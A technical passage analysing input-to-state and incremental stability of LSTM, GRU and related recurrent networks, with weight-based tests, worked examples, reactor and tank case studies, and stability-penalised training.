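Terzi and colleagues check the eigenvalues with Jury's criterion, a standard test on the coefficients of a polynomial. There is also a shortcut. The second row of A is ō times the first, so one eigenvalue is zero, and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries:

s = f̄ + ō ī ‖R_g‖

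The matrix is Schur stable exactly when s < 1, which is the condition in their Proposition 1. The shortcut also gives A^k = s^(k−1) A, so after the first step the bound on the effect of the initial state is multiplied by s at each step. For the seven-unit reactor network, ō = 0.61 and ‖R_g‖ = 0.4, with the other bounds as before, so s = 0.82 + 0.61 × 0.51 × 0.4, or about 0.94. The bound then halves about every 12 steps, or two minutes at the network's 10-second sampling time.

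### One test inside the other

The reactor network fails the Lyapunov test, because (1 + 0.61) × 0.82 = 1.32. The trouble is that V gives c and h equal weight. Suppose we use V = |c|₁ + p|h|₁ instead, with some p > 0. The same calculation now leads to

(1 + p ō) f̄ < 1 and (1 + p ō) ī |R_g|₁ < p

The first inequality limits p from above, by (1 − f̄)/(f̄ ō). The second limits it from below, by ī|R_g|₁/(1 − ō ī|R_g|₁), provided that ō ī|R_g|₁ < 1. Some p fits between the two limits exactly when

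f̄ + ō ī |R_g|₁ < 1

This is the matrix test written in the 1-norm. In the one-unit example with r = 1.5, p must lie between 1.2 and 2, so p = 1.5 works but p = 1 does not.

Every network that passes the Lyapunov test therefore passes the matrix test in the 1-norm, but it may still fail the Euclidean version. One example has four units with all gates fixed at 1/2, and an R_g with 1.1 everywhere in its first row and zeros elsewhere. The 1-norm of R_g is 1.1, and the two numbers in the Lyapunov test are 0.75 and 0.825, so the network passes. The Euclidean norm of R_g is 2.2, which gives s = 1.05, so the network fails the Euclidean test. Since ISS in one norm implies ISS in the others, an engineer can try the matrix test in several norms, and the network needs to pass in only one.

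### Several layers

In a deep LSTM, each layer above the first takes as input the hidden state of the layer below, whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, so its gate bounds follow from the usual formula with u_max = 1. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) derives these bounds layer by layer.

Bounded signals between layers are not enough to make the whole network ISS. The upper layer's state must also converge to zero when the network's input and biases are zero. This requires the signal from the lower layer to converge to zero, which it does because the lower layer is also ISS.

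The matrix test shows this for both layers at once. We stack the four norms ‖c₁‖, ‖h₁‖, ‖c₂‖ and ‖h₂‖ into one vector. Because layer 2 does not feed back into layer 1, the 4×4 matrix that bounds the next step has A₁ in its upper left corner, A₂ in its lower right corner and zeros in the upper right. Its eigenvalues are those of A₁ and A₂, regardless of the lower left corner. That corner contains the weights through which layer 1 feeds the candidate of layer 2. These weights can be arbitrarily large without affecting the test, although larger weights increase the constants in the ISS bound.

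*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* proves the multi-layer case by inserting the bound for each layer into the next. If two layers have the same s, the initial state of layer 1 can affect layer 2 through any of the steps up to time t, and summing over these steps gives a factor of (t + 1)s^t. With s = 0.944, this factor rises to about 6.8 after 16 steps and then decays. A deep network can therefore pass the stability test and still have a bound that grows for many steps. The paper's final bound includes the candidate bias of the last layer only. A bias in a lower layer also keeps the state away from zero, so the bound should have one more term per layer, but the test stays the same.

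### What the tests demand of the weights

Both papers bound each gate by the sigmoid of a sum of absolute values, so each bound is at least 1/2. Since ō ≥ 1/2, the first inequality of the Lyapunov test requires f̄ < 2/3. The sigmoid reaches 2/3 at ln 2, or about 0.69. With inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the absolute values of the weights and bias in each row of the forget gate must therefore sum to less than 0.69.

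That is the limit when the output gate has no weights or bias at all. If z_f and z_o are the largest row sums for the forget gate and the output gate, the inequality becomes

z_f < ln(1 + e^(−z_o))

which allows 0.31 for z_o = 1 and only 0.13 for z_o = 2.

LSTM software often initializes the forget bias to 1, which alone exceeds the limit. A forget bias of −1 also exceeds it, because the test uses the absolute value. Yet a negative forget bias makes a unit forget faster, which should help stability.

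With a forget gate below 2/3, less than 2% of the current content of c remains after ten steps. Anything the network remembers for longer has to pass through the loop from h back into the candidate. This loop can evidently carry enough information to model a system with a longer response. Bonassi and colleagues trained a five-unit network under both inequalities on the simulated pH reactor, whose step response lasts about 30 to 40 samples according to Terzi and colleagues. After an initial transient, the network reached a fit of 98%.

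The matrix test accepts any forget bound below 1, but then it limits the loop. Solving s < 1 for the recurrent weights gives

‖R_g‖ < (1 − f̄)/(ō ī) ≤ 4(1 − f̄)

because ō and ī are each at least 1/2. The right-hand side is 2 for f̄ = 0.5, but 0.2 for f̄ = 0.95 and 0.04 for f̄ = 0.99. A network can have a long memory in c or a strong loop through h, and the test makes it pay for one with the other. For the reactor network, the actual gate bounds lower the limit from 0.72 to 0.58, and training ended at 0.4.

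A wider input range also makes the tests harder to pass. Suppose the forget gate of a single unit is σ(u) and the other gates are fixed at 1/2. For inputs up to 1, the forget bound is 0.73 and the matrix test is met when |r| is below 1.08. For inputs up to 3, the forget bound is 0.95 and the limit on |r| drops to 0.19. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021), a survey, states its conditions for inputs between −1 and 1, so they must be checked again for a wider range.

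The proofs require only that no gate exceeds its bound, so tighter bounds can be used without changing them. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* inserts its refined bounds into A and proves that s never increases from one round of refinement to the next. Keeping the sign of the bias can matter more than the refinement. Suppose a forget gate has a bias of −3, its absolute weights add up to 1, and the other gate bounds are 1/2. The absolute-value formula gives a bound of σ(4) = 0.98, so ‖R_g‖ must be below about 0.07. The paper's signed formula gives 1/2, which raises the limit to 2. The gate actually never exceeds σ(−2) = 0.12, and using that as the bound would raise the limit to about 3.5. The 2/3 limit in the Lyapunov test also comes from a loose gate bound. If the output gate never exceeds 0.1, setting ō to 0.1 lets the forget gate go up to 0.91.

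*Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) gives conditions under which repeated LSTM updates bring any two states closer together, a property related to input-to-state stability, and describes these conditions as "fairly restrictive". In its experiments, networks that satisfied them still performed well on a number of tasks.

### Certified and true ranges for one unit

The one-unit example is simple enough to compare the tests with the network's actual stability. All gates are 1/2 and the norm of R_g is |r|. The first Lyapunov inequality is 0.75 < 1, which always holds. The second is 0.75|r| < 1, so the Lyapunov test is satisfied when |r| < 1.33. The matrix test requires 0.5 + 0.25|r| < 1, so it is satisfied when |r| < 2.

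To find the true range of r, we set u and b_g to zero. The linearised unit then has the eigenvalues 0 and 1/2 + r/4 found earlier, so zero attracts nearby states when r lies between −6 and 2.

This covers only states near zero, but for one unit the argument extends to all states. After the first step, h equals (1/2)tanh(c), so

c⁺ = c/2 + (1/2) tanh((r/2) tanh(c))

Let c be positive; the negative case follows by symmetry. The second term has magnitude less than |r|c/4 unless r is zero. For r between 0 and 2, c⁺ is therefore positive and below c. For r between −6 and 0, c⁺ is at most c/2 and above −c. In both cases |c| shrinks at every step, so the state decays to zero from every initial value. By the compactness argument from the previous section, the unit is ISS for bounded inputs.

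Outside this range it is not. For r = 4 the unit has the two extra resting points described earlier, and for r = −8 it ends up jumping between c = 0.25 and c = −0.25 forever, without any input. Some values of r side by side, where a test accepts the unit if its number is below 1:

| r | Lyapunov test, 0.75·∣r∣ | Matrix test, s | Eigenvalue 1/2 + r/4 | ISS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 6 | 2.5 | −1.5 | no |
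| −5 | 3.75 | 1.75 | −0.75 | yes |
| −1.5 | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 | yes |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | no |

The Lyapunov test certifies a third of the true range, and the matrix test certifies half. The matrix test is exact for positive r, because s equals the eigenvalue there, so it is conservative only for negative r.

### What the norms throw away

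Both tests use the norm of r, which is the same for r and −r, so they treat stabilising feedback as if it amplified the state. When r is negative, a positive c produces a positive h, which makes the candidate negative and lowers c. This feedback is stabilising unless it is strong enough to overshoot.

The tests also combine gate values that may never occur together. Suppose the forget gate of a single unit is σ(3u) and its input gate is σ(−3u), with the output gate fixed at 1/2 and inputs between −1 and 1. Both gate bounds are 0.95, so the matrix test accepts only |r| < 0.1. In reality the two gates always add up to 1. When one is wide open, the other is nearly shut. Apart from the effect of the input on the candidate, |c| changes in each step by a factor of at most

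f + (1 − f)|r|/2

once h is at most |c|/2 in size. This factor stays below 1 for every |r| < 2, so the unit is ISS over a range twenty times as wide as the certified one.

The same thing happens across units, because f̄ is the maximum over the whole layer and ‖R_g‖ is the norm of the whole matrix. Suppose two unconnected units have input and output gates fixed at 1/2. The first has a forget gate of 0.9 and r = 0.3, and the second has a forget gate of 0.5 and r = 1.5. Both pass when tested separately, with s = 0.975 and s = 0.875. Testing them as one layer combines the first unit's forget gate with the second unit's recurrent weight, which gives s = 0.9 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.275, so the layer fails even though both units are ISS and do not interact.

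A network that fails a sufficient condition of this kind may still be ISS, as the unit with r = −5 shows. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* describes its conventionally trained networks as not ISS on the grounds that they violate such conditions. They may well not be ISS, but the violations don't prove it. A proof has to show some behaviour that ISS forbids. One way to look for such behaviour, which takes little computation, is to linearise the network at zero with the input and the candidate biases set to zero. An eigenvalue with absolute value above 1 means that some states arbitrarily close to zero move away from it. If a network fails the weight tests but its eigenvalues all have absolute values below 1, these checks don't establish whether it is ISS.

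## Incremental stability, or when two runs of a network converge

ISS limits how far a network's state can stray from zero. But a plant under steady load keeps its model's state away from zero for days. The engineer then needs to know whether a model that started from a guessed state, or received bad sensor data for a minute, will still end up where it would have been otherwise. Incremental ISS (δISS) guarantees this by limiting the distance between two runs of the same network.

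In the definition that Terzi and colleagues adopt, a network is δISS if there are a function β of class KL and a function γ of class K∞ such that

‖x₁(k) − x₂(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖, k) + γ(max ‖u₁ − u₂‖)

at every step k, for any two initial states in the region considered and any two admissible input sequences. If both runs receive the same input, the last term is zero and the runs converge. If the inputs always differ a little, the states end up differing by a limited amount.

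ISS is the special case in which one of the two runs stays at zero. An LSTM without a candidate bias has such a run, and substituting it for x₂ in the δISS inequality gives the ISS bound. De Carli and colleagues recall that δISS systems are a strict subset of ISS systems, so ISS does not imply δISS. The δISS inequality needs no term for b_g because both runs have the same bias. It therefore describes the trained network with its bias fixed, whereas the ISS inequality covers a family of networks with different biases.

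A δISS network therefore has exactly one resting point for each constant input. A run inside a bounded invariant set of diameter D and the same run m steps later receive the same input, so x(k + m) and x(k) are at most β(D, k) apart. This bound does not depend on m and goes to zero as k grows, so the run converges, and its limit is a resting point. Two different resting points would be two runs that never approach each other, which δISS rules out. If the input repeats every p steps, the same argument with m a multiple of p shows that the state converges to a single cycle that also repeats every p steps.

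### A short anomaly with a permanent effect

The earlier unit with two resting points under a held input is ISS but not δISS. In that unit only the initial state decides between the two points. It is also possible for a brief disturbance to move an ISS network from one resting point to another. Fix the input and output gates of a single unit at 1/2, take the candidate from the input alone, and let h control the forget gate:

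c⁺ = σ(12h − 3) c + (1/2) tanh(u)

h⁺ = (1/2) tanh(c⁺)

A larger h opens the forget gate, so c retains more, which makes h larger still. Without input, each step only multiplies c by the forget gate, so c decays to zero and the unit is ISS. It even passes the matrix test for ISS, since r = 0 gives s = f̄, which is always below 1.

Now suppose the input is held at 0.4. Starting from zero, the unit settles at c = 0.226 and h = 0.11. If the input then jumps to 1 for five steps, the cell state climbs to 0.898 and falls back to 0.226 once the input returns to 0.4. If the input stays at 1 for a sixth step, the cell state reaches 1.086, which is past a tipping point at 0.914. It then keeps climbing even after the input returns to 0.4, and settles at a second resting point, c = 3.99, where h stays near 0.50 instead of 0.11.

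The chaos-free network, a gated architecture from 2017, also computes its candidate without h. De Carli and colleagues prove that it is ISS for any weights, but they need a condition on the weights to prove δISS, because the gates still depend on h.

### Chaos without input

In a chaotic system, the state stays bounded but never settles or repeats, and runs that start close together separate exponentially until the bound on the state limits the distance between them. If the distance doubles at every step, then after 20 steps an error of one millionth in the initial state has grown to about 1.

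Laurent and von Brecht showed in 2017 that small LSTMs and GRUs can behave this way even without input, and they proposed the chaos-free network as a remedy. According to De Carli and colleagues, the states of such LSTMs and GRUs can move on strange attractors, which are sets with a fractal structure. These networks are deterministic, and their outputs stay within every bound computed from the weights. But nobody knows the initial state exactly, so beyond some number of steps we can predict little more than that the output lies within those bounds.

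ISS rules out chaos without input, because the state must then decay to zero (if there is a candidate bias, only once it is removed). But an ISS network can still be chaotic under a persistent input. For example, we can take any LSTM that is chaotic without input and add an input u by replacing the candidate bias b_g with b_g · u and adding K(u − 1), for some large K, to the argument of every input gate. Under the constant input u = 1, the network behaves as before, so it is chaotic. Under u = 0, the candidate bias is gone and the input gates are almost shut, so the state decays to zero. By the compactness argument for ISS, the modified network is therefore ISS for bounded inputs. A δISS network can't be chaotic under a constant input, because its state must settle.

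### A weight test for δISS

Terzi and colleagues derive their test by following the distance between two runs through one step. Let the indices 1 and 2 mark the runs, and write δc = c₁ − c₂ and δh = h₁ − h₂. Adding and subtracting two mixed terms splits the difference of the cell updates into four parts:

c₁⁺ − c₂⁺ = f₁ ∘ δc + (f₁ − f₂) ∘ c₂ + i₁ ∘ (g₁ − g₂) + (i₁ − i₂) ∘ g₂

Each part has a simple bound. The gate bounds limit the gates and candidates, c̄ limits c₂ inside the invariant set, and the Lipschitz constants limit how much a gate or candidate changes when h changes. If both runs receive the same input, this gives:

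| Part | Size at most |
|---|---|
| f₁ ∘ δc | f̄ ‖δc‖ |
| (f₁ − f₂) ∘ c₂ | (1/4) ‖R_f‖ c̄ ‖δh‖ |
| i₁ ∘ (g₁ − g₂) | ī ‖R_g‖ ‖δh‖ |
| (i₁ − i₂) ∘ g₂ | (1/4) ‖R_i‖ ḡ ‖δh‖ |

If the inputs differ, the last three parts each gain a similar term with W in place of R and u₁ − u₂ in place of δh. Collecting the factors of ‖δh‖ in one number,

α = (1/4) ‖R_f‖ c̄ + ī ‖R_g‖ + (1/4) ‖R_i‖ ḡ

we get ‖δc⁺‖ ≤ f̄ ‖δc‖ + α ‖δh‖ for equal inputs. The hidden state splits in the same way:

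h₁⁺ − h₂⁺ = o₁ ∘ (tanh(c₁⁺) − tanh(c₂⁺)) + (o₁ − o₂) ∘ tanh(c₂⁺)

so ‖δh⁺‖ ≤ ō ‖δc⁺‖ + q ‖δh‖ with q = (1/4) tanh(c̄) ‖R_o‖. The two inequalities together have the coefficient matrix A_δ with rows (f̄, α) and (ō f̄, ō α + q). If A_δ is Schur stable, the network is δISS on the invariant set, for the same reason as in the ISS test.

Terzi and colleagues express Schur stability as a pair of inequalities. The determinant of A_δ is just f̄q, and with this the pair reduces to a single condition:

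ō α < (1 − f̄)(1 − q)

A_δ is the matrix for ISS plus nonnegative terms, so every network that passes this test also passes the matrix test for ISS, as Terzi and colleagues state in a corollary. The added terms contain R_f, R_i and R_o, the weights through which h affects the gates. In the one-unit example the gates are fixed, so the network passes both tests exactly when |r| < 2. In the unit with two resting points, the forget gate depends steeply on h, and A_δ has an eigenvalue of about 13 even with refined gate bounds.

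Because c̄ grows like 1/(1 − f̄), a long memory is more expensive here than in the ISS test. Even if the other recurrent weights are all zero, the condition requires

‖R_f‖ < 4(1 − f̄)²/(ō ī ḡ)

while the ISS test limited R_g in proportion to 1 − f̄ and placed no direct limit on R_f. Moving the forget gate bound from 0.9 to 0.99 thus makes the limit on ‖R_f‖ a hundred times smaller.

### How quickly the reactor network forgets

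For the seven-unit reactor network, Terzi and colleagues obtained a matrix A_δ with rows (0.819, 0.215) and (0.502, 0.135). Its spectral radius (the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue) is 0.95. Recomputing the matrix from the rounded gate bounds and norms given earlier produces almost the same entries and again a spectral radius of 0.95.

The bound on the distance between two runs with equal inputs therefore shrinks by about 5% per step. It halves about every 14 steps (ln 2/(−ln 0.951)), or 140 seconds, and falls to one hundredth in about 92 steps, or a little over 15 minutes. The reactor responds to a step change in its input within 30 to 40 samples, so the bound shrinks more slowly than the reactor responds. The two runs may well converge faster than the bound guarantees.

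For this network, the δISS test is only slightly stricter than the ISS test, where s was already 0.944, because training had pushed the recurrent gate weights almost to zero. If their norms were 0.1 instead of 0.01 and nothing else changed, the spectral radius would be 1.003 and the network would fail the δISS test.

### Recovery time

In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara and colleagues relax this test just as they relax the ISS test, by computing A_δ from the refined invariant sets. They then turn δISS into a quantity that a specification could include, the recovery time. Suppose two runs start from the same state, one receives anomalous inputs for a while, and both receive the same inputs from step t₀ on. The recovery time is the number of steps after t₀ until the two outputs stay within a chosen tolerance e of each other, or infinity if they never do.

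Measuring the recovery time requires particular inputs, but an upper bound needs only the weights. However violent the anomaly, both states are still in the invariant set at t₀, provided that the anomalous inputs stay within the admissible range. Their distance is then at most

D = 2√n · √(c̄² + η²)

where n is the number of units and η the bound on the entries of h. From there the distance shrinks at the rate set by the spectral radius ρ of A_δ. The recovery time is thus at most the first t from which on

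‖C‖ · μ(t) · ρ^t · D ≤ e

where μ(t) is a correction factor that the paper computes from A_δ.

For the reactor network, D is about 14.3 and the correction factor is about 1.04. If ‖C‖ is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1 on the scaled output, the bound is about 100 steps, or 17 minutes. Halving the tolerance adds 14 steps. The bound does not depend on the anomaly's length or severity, so actual recovery from a slight disturbance can be much faster.

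### What the experiments found

The paper's simpler experiment used the 20 randomly initialised one-unit networks mentioned earlier. The input was constant at 0.5, except for a single step at 1. After 20 rounds of refinement, the spectral radius was 32% lower on average, and all 20 networks passed the test, including some that had failed before. The estimates of recovery time also moved closer to the measured values. The averages probably understate this improvement, because they count an infinite bound as 100 steps. However, these networks were probably an easy case, because their input, recurrent and output weights were all positive, and the matrix test is exact for the one-unit example when r is positive.

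In the other experiment, which was closer to practice, Yoshihara and colleagues simulated two connected water tanks and trained a 22-unit LSTM to predict both levels one step ahead from the pump signal and two noisy level readings. A penalty in training pushed the spectral radius towards 1 − ε, with ε between 0.1 and 0.5. As ε increased, recovery became faster but the prediction error grew. Refinement lowered the recovery bound much less than in the one-unit networks. One likely reason is that the penalty had already made the recurrent gate weights small, leaving little to refine.

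They also compared a network trained with ε = 0.05 to a baseline trained without a penalty, and to three networks whose training data contained random pulses on the level readings. In the test, both readings were too high by 1, 5 or 9 for about ten steps, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest errors. The middle column shows the network trained with pulses of up to 10, which recovered fastest of the three pulse-trained networks. The paper doesn't specify the unit of time.

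| | Baseline | Trained with pulses | Trained for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute prediction error | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Recovery time, readings off by 1 | 21.31 | 4.49 | 0.86 |
| Recovery time, readings off by 9 | 24.39 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Upper bound on recovery time | infinite | infinite | 19.32 |
| Largest deviation, readings off by 1 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Largest deviation, readings off by 9 | 1.23 | 5.88 | 2.80 |
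| Spectral radius of A_δ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 0.948 |

The stable network recovered more than 20 times as fast as the baseline, but its prediction error was somewhat larger. The false readings also caused larger errors in it, at worst 2.80 compared with 1.23 for the baseline. This may be because a network that forgets quickly has to rely more on the current reading, while one with a long memory can partly discount a reading that contradicts it. The paper concludes that its approach ensures resilience better than training on disturbed data. The results support this for recovery time, but an engineer who cares about peak error might prefer the baseline, since a tank can overflow during the anomaly, before recovery begins.

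The bound of 19.32 is almost 19 times the longest recovery measured. The baseline fails the test by eleven orders of magnitude, yet it recovered in every trial. Moderate weights can produce a spectral radius this large. Each row of the forget gate has 22 recurrent weights, three input weights and a bias. If their absolute values average 1, they sum to 26, and 1/(1 − f̄) is about e²⁶, or 2 × 10¹¹. This factor enters A_δ through c̄. A network of this width, trained without a penalty, will therefore almost always fail the test, whether or not its runs converge.

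The paper warns that the loss of accuracy is likely to be greater for tasks that need a long memory, and that the method can do harm if the system being modelled is unstable. Two runs of an unstable system may diverge under the same input, and an accurate model must reproduce that divergence.

### Contraction

A network is contractive if a single step with the same input brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor κ < 1, measured in some norm:

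‖F(x₁, u) − F(x₂, u)‖ ≤ κ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Contraction implies δISS with an exponential rate, as long as F doesn't change too steeply with u. Singh and Raman write the resulting bound as a sum over past input differences, weighting the difference from j steps ago by κ^j. The weights sum to 1/(1 − κ), so a network with a longer memory (κ closer to 1) is also more sensitive to a lasting input error.

The test of Terzi and colleagues also certifies contraction, but in a weighted distance instead of the Euclidean norm. For the reactor network, this distance is ‖δc‖ + 0.26 ‖δh‖, and it shrinks by a factor of κ = 0.951 at every step. The weights 1 and 0.26 come from an eigenvector of the transpose of A_δ. In this distance, a lasting input error can have up to 1/(1 − κ), or about 20, times the effect of the same error in a single step.

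The one-unit example shows how much the test can miss. After the first step, the update depends only on c and u, and its slope with respect to c is

1/2 + (r/4) · p

where p is a product of two derivatives of tanh and lies between 0 and 1. For every r between −6 and 2 this slope stays strictly between −1 and 1, with some margin, whatever the input. The unit is therefore δISS over its whole ISS range, but the test certifies only the values between −2 and 2.

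### Fading memory and the echo state property

An echo state network is a recurrent network whose recurrent weights are random and stay fixed, so that training only sets the output map. In the notation used for the LSTM, its state follows

x⁺ = (1 − ℓ)x + ℓ tanh(Wu + Rx + b)

where the leak ℓ is between 0 and 1. Training can't repair an unstable choice of R, so the designer has to make sure beforehand that the network has the echo state property: any two runs with the same bounded input converge, and the present state is a function of the input history alone. A related notion, fading memory, requires this function to be continuous when differences in the distant past count for less and less. δISS implies both. For fading memory, wait until β has made the effect of the older state negligible; what remains depends on finitely many recent inputs, and it does so continuously.

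Singh and Raman go further and claim that the echo state property and ISS are equivalent for these networks. For one direction, they assume that the network is contractive and deduce both properties. This shows that contraction is sufficient for each property, but not that either implies the other. For the opposite direction, they only sketch an argument that a uniform echo state property yields contraction in a suitable norm. Small examples can test each part of the claim.

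ISS does not imply the echo state property. One counterexample is a network of two units with ℓ = 1, no bias, input weights 1.5 and 8, and both rows of R equal to (1.5, −1.5). Without input, both units compute the same value in the first step, so their difference is zero and the state is exactly zero after the second step. The states are bounded by 1, so the compactness argument applies and the network is ISS. But when the input is held at 1, the second unit saturates near 1 and the first follows x₁⁺ ≈ tanh(1.5x₁), which has stable resting points near 0.86 and −0.86. The initial state determines which one it reaches. Both eigenvalues of R are zero, so this network also satisfies the popular rule of thumb that the spectral radius of R should be below 1.

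The echo state property does not imply ISS either, if the network has a bias. A network with one unit, ℓ = 1, R = 1/2 and b = 1 is contractive, so the effect of any initial state fades. But without input it settles near 0.90 rather than at zero, and the ISS inequality that Singh and Raman use has no term for the bias. As with the LSTM, one can treat the bias as a second input, or measure distance from the resting point instead of zero.

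The sketched step to contraction fails for a single unit with ℓ = 1, R = 1 and no bias, x⁺ = tanh(x + u). If two runs with the same input are a distance d apart, they are at most 2 tanh(d/2) apart after the next step, which is less than d. Repeating this brings the distance to zero at a speed that does not depend on the input, so the network has the echo state property uniformly and is even δISS. But the slope at x + u = 0 is 1, and in one dimension every norm is a multiple of the absolute value, so no norm gives a contraction factor κ < 1. Without input, the state decays to zero more slowly than any exponential. If it starts at 1, it is still at 0.12 after 100 steps and at 0.04 after 1,000.

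Replacing ISS with δISS does give an equivalence. On a compact invariant set with inputs from a compact set, a continuous network is δISS exactly when runs with equal inputs converge at a speed that depends on neither the initial states nor the input. That δISS implies this convergence follows directly from the definition. The proof of the converse repeats the compactness argument for ISS, with a Lyapunov function that measures the distance between two runs instead of the distance from zero. Contraction is stronger than both, and the difference matters to an engineer because only an exponential rate gives a half-life, such as the reactor network's 140 seconds.

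## Obtaining a stable network by training or by architecture

The tests described so far apply to a network whose weights are already fixed. An engineer who wants a stable network can train a network as usual and test it afterwards, build the test into the training, or choose an architecture that is stable whatever weights training produces. All three approaches presuppose that the plant is stable.

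In *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020), Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini checked the four-tank system for ISS and δISS before training on it. ISS followed from the structure, since every tank is ISS on its own. For δISS they relied on 2,000 simulations with random initial states and inputs, which are good evidence but not a proof.

### Testing after training

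A network can be trained as usual and tested for stability afterwards, but ordinary networks rarely pass. In *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) trained seven-unit networks on the pH reactor, with 30 runs each for the GRU and the minimal gated unit, a simpler relative of the GRU. When training did not encourage stability, no network satisfied its δISS test at any point in training. The usual initial forget bias of 1 contributes to this, because it makes the bound on the forget gate at least 0.73 before training begins.

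The tests are also conservative. For the GRU, *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems with Gated Recurrent Neural Network-based* (2025) attributes this to worst-case norm bounds and global Lipschitz constants, which the LSTM tests also use.

### Constraints and penalties

Bonassi and colleagues imposed the two inequalities of their Lyapunov test on their five-unit LSTM as hard constraints, using *fmincon*, a general-purpose MATLAB solver that minimises a function subject to constraints. This works for a network with 146 trainable parameters. The optimisers engineers use for larger networks, such as Adam, follow the gradient of a single loss function and don't handle constraints of this kind.

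Terzi and colleagues therefore moved the δISS condition into the loss. In the notation of the previous section, the network passes when

r = ō α − (1 − f̄)(1 − q)

is negative. This number is the residual of the inequality. The intended loss is

mean squared error + ρ⁺ max(r, 0) + ρ⁻ min(r, 0)

with ρ⁺ = 0.004 and ρ⁻ = 0.00002, plus similar terms for a second inequality that was never close to failing. A violation of 0.1 costs as much as a root-mean-square error of 0.02 on the scaled output. Inside the permitted region the slope is 200 times smaller, so training gains almost nothing from a larger margin and can concentrate on accuracy. It ended at r = −0.049.

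The 2019 version of the paper prints minus signs in front of both penalty terms, which would reward violations and penalise margin. The signs are presumably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite and the trained network passed the test, but anyone who copies the formula should correct them.

The network met the condition with the tiny recurrent gate weights reported earlier. Inside the invariant set, h can shift a forget gate by at most about 0.004 from its value at h = 0, so in practice the network's gates depend only on the input.

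A penalty discourages violations of the stability condition but does not rule them out. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* adds two safeguards. The penalty starts before the limit, at a safety margin of 0.05, and the procedure saves a set of weights only if it improves the validation error and passes the stability test. Any weights that training returns are therefore certified, though training may not find a set that meets both requirements.

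### The infinity-norm condition and an industrial oven

The same paper derives its own ISS condition for an LSTM layer:

f̄ + ī ‖R_g‖∞ < 1

Unlike the matrix test of Terzi and colleagues, this condition doesn't contain the output gate bound ō. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* presents this as an advantage, based on the intuition that a penalty with fewer parameters makes training steadier. The proof also gives a simple decay rate, since the effect of the initial state shrinks at every step by the factor on the left-hand side of the condition.

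But the condition is stricter than necessary, because the proof requires the infinity norm of the 2×2 matrix A to be below 1 when Schur stability would be enough. In the infinity norm, the matrix test requires only f̄ + ō ī ‖R_g‖∞ < 1, and ō is always below 1. For the one-unit example, the new condition certifies |r| < 1, half the range that the matrix test certifies.

The paper tested the condition on data from a shrink tunnel, an oven that shrinks plastic film around groups of bottles. The networks predicted 12 temperatures from seven inputs: four heater settings, the grid voltage, the fan frequency and a sensor that detects bottles at the entrance. The data came from 12 experiments of 2 to 7.5 hours, sampled every 30 seconds, and one experiment served as the test. The three-layer LSTM had about 78,000 parameters and the GRU about 890,000, while a model built from the physics of the oven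 had 74 parameters.

The LSTM trained for stability had the highest median fit across the temperatures, slightly ahead of the GRU trained for stability. Both did better than the same architectures trained without a penalty, and the physical model came last. The paper suggests that promoting stability helps a network generalise. This is plausible because the oven is stable and the penalty excludes unstable models.

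However, the comparison is biased towards the penalised networks, because an automatic search chose the layer sizes and learning rate that worked best with the penalty, and the unpenalised networks used the same settings. The unpenalised networks might have matched the penalised ones if they had been given their own search. A single test experiment isn't enough to settle this.

### Gated units that average

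The GRU forms its new state as a weighted average, h⁺ = z ∘ h + (1 − z) ∘ g, and this makes its ISS condition quite different from that of the LSTM. Without input and bias, the candidate g = tanh(R_g (f ∘ h)) is at most f̄ ‖R_g‖∞ times as large as h. If this factor is below 1, each entry of h⁺ is an average of something no larger than ‖h‖∞ and something smaller. The GRU is therefore ISS if

f̄ ‖R_g‖∞ < 1

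Since every unit has its own z, the argument has to work entry by entry, which is why it uses the infinity norm.

The update gate z does not appear in the condition, so a GRU can retain 99% of its state at every step without a tighter limit on R_g. The LSTM's matrix test, however, tightens that limit as the forget gate bound rises.

For δISS, one follows the difference between two runs, as with the LSTM. The change in z between the runs adds a term, and the condition becomes

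(f̄ + ¼‖R_f‖∞) ‖R_g‖∞ + ¼‖R_z‖∞ (1 + ḡ)/(1 − z̄) < 1

where z̄ is the gate bound of the update gate. Now long memory has a price. With z̄ = 0.99 and ḡ close to 1, ‖R_z‖∞ has to stay below about 0.02, so h may hardly influence the update gate. The penalised LSTM arrived at almost the same arrangement by training.

The minimal gated unit has a single gate f, which does the work of both GRU gates:

g = tanh(W_g u + R_g (f ∘ h) + b_g)

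h⁺ = (1 − f) ∘ h + f ∘ g

It needs two thirds of the GRU's weights in each layer. The ISS condition is again f̄ ‖R_g‖∞ < 1. For δISS, De Carli and colleagues require

f̄ + f̄² ‖R_g‖∞ + ¼‖R_f‖∞ (f̄ ‖R_g‖∞ + ḡ + 1) < 1

This condition gives away more than necessary. It replaces both f and 1 − f by the bound f̄, although the two add up to 1 and can't both be large. Suppose that R_f is zero and f̄ is 0.73. The published condition then limits ‖R_g‖∞ to 0.50. If we keep the average intact, as in the ISS proof, the limit is 1/f̄, or 1.37. With R_f included, the same reasoning gives

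f̄ + (1 − f̄)κ + ¼‖R_f‖∞ (1 + ḡ) < 1, with κ = (f̄ + ¼‖R_f‖∞) ‖R_g‖∞

which accepts every network that the published condition accepts, and more.

### Keeping a small network inside the permitted region

De Carli and colleagues compared several ways to train the minimal gated unit towards δISS, all of which saved only weights that met the δISS condition. With a penalty alone, the network met the condition in 80% of the training epochs in the median run. Adding a warm start, which takes a few seconds to adjust the initial weights until they meet the condition, raised this to 85%.

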